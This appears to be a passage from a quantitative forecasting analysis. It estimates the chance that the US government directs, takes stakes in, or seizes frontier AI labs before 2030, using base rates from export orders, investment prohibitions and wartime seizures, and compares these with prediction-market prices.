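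But the risk may fall on whichever lab has the most capable model. OpenAI limited a release in late June, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the Anthropic models they had just restricted. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. The White House's request was not an order, but counting it gives three events at two companies, a rate of 0.175 and a 50 percent chance for a given lab.

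The rate has probably not stayed constant since June either. In July, CNBC cited two people who said that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves private releases. In October, Conner called the administration's framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

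If officials start to approve every major release, the useful rate would be the share of releases they delay or limit, rather than a rate per lab-year. The number of orders could fall as government control grows. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could use a holding category in its export rules to publish a general control on models above some technical threshold. One such rule would bind every developer at once, so officials would have less need to write letters to individual companies.

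Forecasters also need to distinguish the chance that a lab receives an order by some date from the chance that it is under one on a given day. If future orders last 18 days, as the June one did, and each lab receives an average of 0.075 a year, a given lab has a 26 percent chance of receiving one by the end of 2030 but only a 0.4 percent chance of being under one on any particular day. The Pentagon's designation has lasted much longer, so the gap between the two probabilities would be far smaller for exclusion from contracts.

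### Stakes and seizures

No lab has announced a government stake since the current wave of deals began in January 2025, a period that covers about ten lab-years. The rule gives a rate of 0.05 stakes per lab-year, or an 18 percent chance for a given lab over four years. OpenAI's chance is presumably higher, since it reportedly offered the shares itself. Only one of the government's 48 deals included a broad veto. If the same proportion held for AI, the chance that a given lab would give the government such a veto over four years would be about 0.4 percent.

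There were also no seizures in the 20 lab-years on record, which gives a rate of 0.5/20, or 0.025 a year. At that rate, the chance of seizure over four years is 9.5 percent for a given lab and 39 percent for at least one of the five.

This estimate comes almost entirely from our choice to add half an event to the count, rather than from evidence. Adding a whole event would raise the chance for a given lab to 18 percent, and adding a third of one would lower it to 6 percent. The 20 lab-years without a seizure rule out a very high rate, since at 0.15 seizures per lab-year there would have been only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. But they can't distinguish a rate of 0.02 from one of 0.0002.

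A longer record, covering about 20 strategic technology companies a year from 1953 to 2025, contains 1,460 company-years and no seizures. The same rule gives a probability of 0.034 percent a year, or 0.14 percent over four years for a given lab and 0.7 percent for at least one of the five. This estimate is about 70 times lower than the one from the shorter record, which also has no seizures, only because the longer record covers more company-years.

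The labs resemble the companies we want to forecast, but their record covers only four years. Most companies in the longer record gave officials no reason to consider a seizure. The figure of 20 companies a year is also a guess. If it were five, the chance for a given lab would rise to 0.55 percent.

*Will the US government control the first AGI* put government control of major innovations at 28 percent by counting technologies instead of company-years. That share cannot go into the formula because it is not a rate over time. The paper also describes the share as a poor forecast on its own, partly because it leaves out competition from China.

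### A rate that jumped

Presidents have prohibited foreign investments often enough for the counts to show a change in the rate. The Congressional Research Service lists two prohibitions from 1988, when Congress created the power, through 2015, and nine from 2016 to April 2026.

A forecaster using the formula at the end of 2015 would have estimated 0.09 orders a year, or about one over the next ten years and four months, but presidents signed nine in that period.

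| Record used | Orders | Years | Rate per year | Chance of at least one order, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2015 | 2 | 27.4 | 0.09 | 31% |
| 1988–April 2026 | 11 | 37.7 | 0.31 | 70% |
| 2016–April 2026 | 9 | 10.3 | 0.92 | 97% |

If the rate had never changed, the chance of nine or more of the eleven orders falling in the last ten years would be less than one in 3,000. The real chance is higher, because we chose 2016 as the dividing line after seeing the orders. Still, the rate almost certainly rose, and the most recent row is the best guide to the next four years.

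Even the recent rate is not steady. Presidents signed no orders between August 2020 and May 2024. If orders came at a constant rate equal to the average since 2016, a period of that length chosen in advance would have about a 4 percent chance of containing none. CFIUS warns that many factors make its yearly trends hard to extrapolate, and that each case depends on its own facts.

The rise also lasted through changes of president, as Obama, Trump and Biden all signed orders after 2015. That is a reason not to assume that orders to AI labs will stop when Trump leaves office. But one export order under one president is much weaker evidence of a lasting change than nine prohibitions under three presidents.

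### Changing the assumptions

The table applies the same formula to different choices of precedent. All the probabilities cover 2027 to 2030.

| Outcome | Assumption | Rate per lab per year | A given lab | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 2023–2026, export order only | 0.075 | 26% | 78% |
| Direction | Pentagon designation also counts | 0.125 | 39% | 92% |
| Direction | Designation and request to OpenAI both count | 0.175 | 50% | 97% |
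| Direction | Count starts in 2016 | 0.035 | 13% | 50% |
| Direction | Count covers 2026 only | 0.30 | 70% | Over 99% |
| Direction | Anthropic has its own rate | 0.375; others 0.031 | 78%; others 12% | 86% |
| Direction | Rate falls when the administration changes | 0.15, then 0.05 | 33% | 86% |
| Seizure | Five labs, 2023–2026 | 0.025 | 9.5% | 39% |
| Seizure | 20 technology companies, 1953–2025 | 0.00034 | 0.14% | 0.7% |
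| Seizure | Same record, but the rate rises twelvefold | 0.0041 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| Seizure | Government seizes the whole industry or nothing | 0.0068 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Seizure | A major war is possible | Varies | 4.1% | 4.6% |

Starting the count in 2016 adds 23 lab-years, because OpenAI, Google and Meta were already doing AI research and Anthropic joined them in 2021. The extra years halve the estimate for direction, but officials had little reason to worry about the models of that time. Counting only 2026 has the opposite problem, because it treats one eventful year as normal.

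For the row on a change of administration, we split the 20 lab-years by president. Labs received no company-specific order in the ten lab-years under Biden, which gives an estimated rate of 0.05 a year, and one in the ten under Trump, which gives 0.15. We apply the Trump rate until January 2029 and the Biden rate afterwards. The gap comes from a single order, which may have been prompted by better AI models rather than the change of president.

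The estimate also depends on what we count as an order. The Cairo Review notes that Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results. We don't count this, because a duty to report is not direction. If we did, and it covered all five labs, that one order would add five events and give the Biden years a much higher rate than the Trump years. But those events would be clustered, and because they came from a single decision, they would carry roughly as much information as one event.

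The twelvefold rise for seizures assumes that officials' willingness to seize companies grows by the same factor as their willingness to prohibit foreign purchases did after 2015. There is no evidence that this has happened. Even a rise that large, which would match the biggest change in the screening record, would leave a given lab's risk below 2 percent.

Clustering affects seizures differently. In 1918 the government took over the whole Bell telephone system rather than a single company. If the government would seize either all the AI labs or none, the natural measure of exposure is 73 years of American history rather than 1,460 company-years, and each lab faces the same risk as the whole group. The 2.7 percent estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that any industry-wide seizure would include AI.

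Presidents seized domestic companies in three wars between 1917 and 1952, which gives a rate of 3.5/110 a year and a 12 percent chance of another such war by the end of 2030. Starting the count in 1917, the year of the railroad seizure, pushes that estimate up. The government took over the telephone network in one of those three wars, so we assume a one-in-three chance that it would take over the AI labs in another. Multiplying the two chances gives a wartime risk of 4 percent, and the small peacetime risk makes up the rest of the total.

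If we count only the years since 1953, which have had no such wars, the 12 percent falls to 2.7 percent and the risk for a given lab falls to about 1 percent. Either way, war accounts for most of the seizure risk, so someone who expects a war with China this decade should estimate a much higher risk than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on everything else.

A seizure risk of 1 to 4 percent per lab by the end of 2030 seems the most reasonable reading of these rows. The 9.5 percent comes from the rule, and the 0.14 percent is right only if AI labs are no more tempting to a government than the average defense supplier of the past 70 years.

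### How do published forecasts compare?

Published forecasts have different deadlines, so we must convert each into a yearly rate before comparing them. Solving the formula for the rate gives rate = −ln(1 − P) / years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Source | Published probability | Rate per year | Same rate over 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, control of any AI company, before 2030 | 40% | 0.146 | 44% |
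| Metaculus (November 2025), control of any US AI company, before 2029 | 20% | 0.071 | 25% |
| Manifold, control of Anthropic, before 2030 | 23% | 0.061 | 22% |
| 2025 workshop, nationalization of a lab, by 2035 | 4% | 0.004 | 1.6% |
| Count, seizure of any of five labs, 2023–2026 | – | 0.125 | 39% |
| Count, seizure of any of five labs, 1953–2025 | – | 0.0017 | 0.7% |

The rate estimated from the labs' own record, which contains no takeovers, falls between the Kalshi and Metaculus rates. This rough agreement is probably a coincidence, since the labs' rate is half an event divided by four years. Metaculus forecasters expected takeovers at about 40 times the rate in the longer historical record, and Kalshi traders at about 85 times. Both multiples are larger than the twelvefold rise in presidential prohibitions.

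A broad definition of control could explain much of the gap. Direction of at least one lab by 2030 is likely in almost every row of the sensitivity table, and seizure is unlikely in nearly all of them. A forecaster who accepted both results could still defend 40 percent by giving even odds that a future order will be severe enough to count as "operational control." The Manifold question *Will the US government take control of Anthropic* leaves less room for this explanation, because it requires dominant control and direct managerial authority over the company or its major technologies. Its 23 percent is more than five times our highest figure for a given lab, excluding the one from the rule.

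Thin trading is probably part of the explanation too. Octagon AI lists a Kalshi bet against a takeover at 62 cents. If the true chance of a takeover were near 1 percent, that bet would earn on average almost 15 percent a year until the end of 2029, before fees. But taking the other side of all 419 contracts traded would have cost only about $260, and few professional traders would bother to correct a price for a bet that small.

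Traders on another Manifold market, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, seem to expect nationalizations to cluster. They gave hard nationalization a 21 percent chance for OpenAI, 25 percent for Anthropic, 19 percent for Google DeepMind, 30 percent for xAI and 39 percent for some other frontier company. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80 percent, but the traders put it at 47 percent. Together, the prices imply that if the government nationalizes any lab, it will nationalize about three on average. The market had only nine traders, so the prices may be inconsistent.

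The workshop's 4 percent for nationalization is the published figure closest to the counts. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defined the event so narrowly that a question about any takeover at any time would probably have produced a higher number. Most of the workshop's better-known 34 percent comes from consortia and voluntary contracts, so the counts of orders and seizures aren't evidence for or against it.
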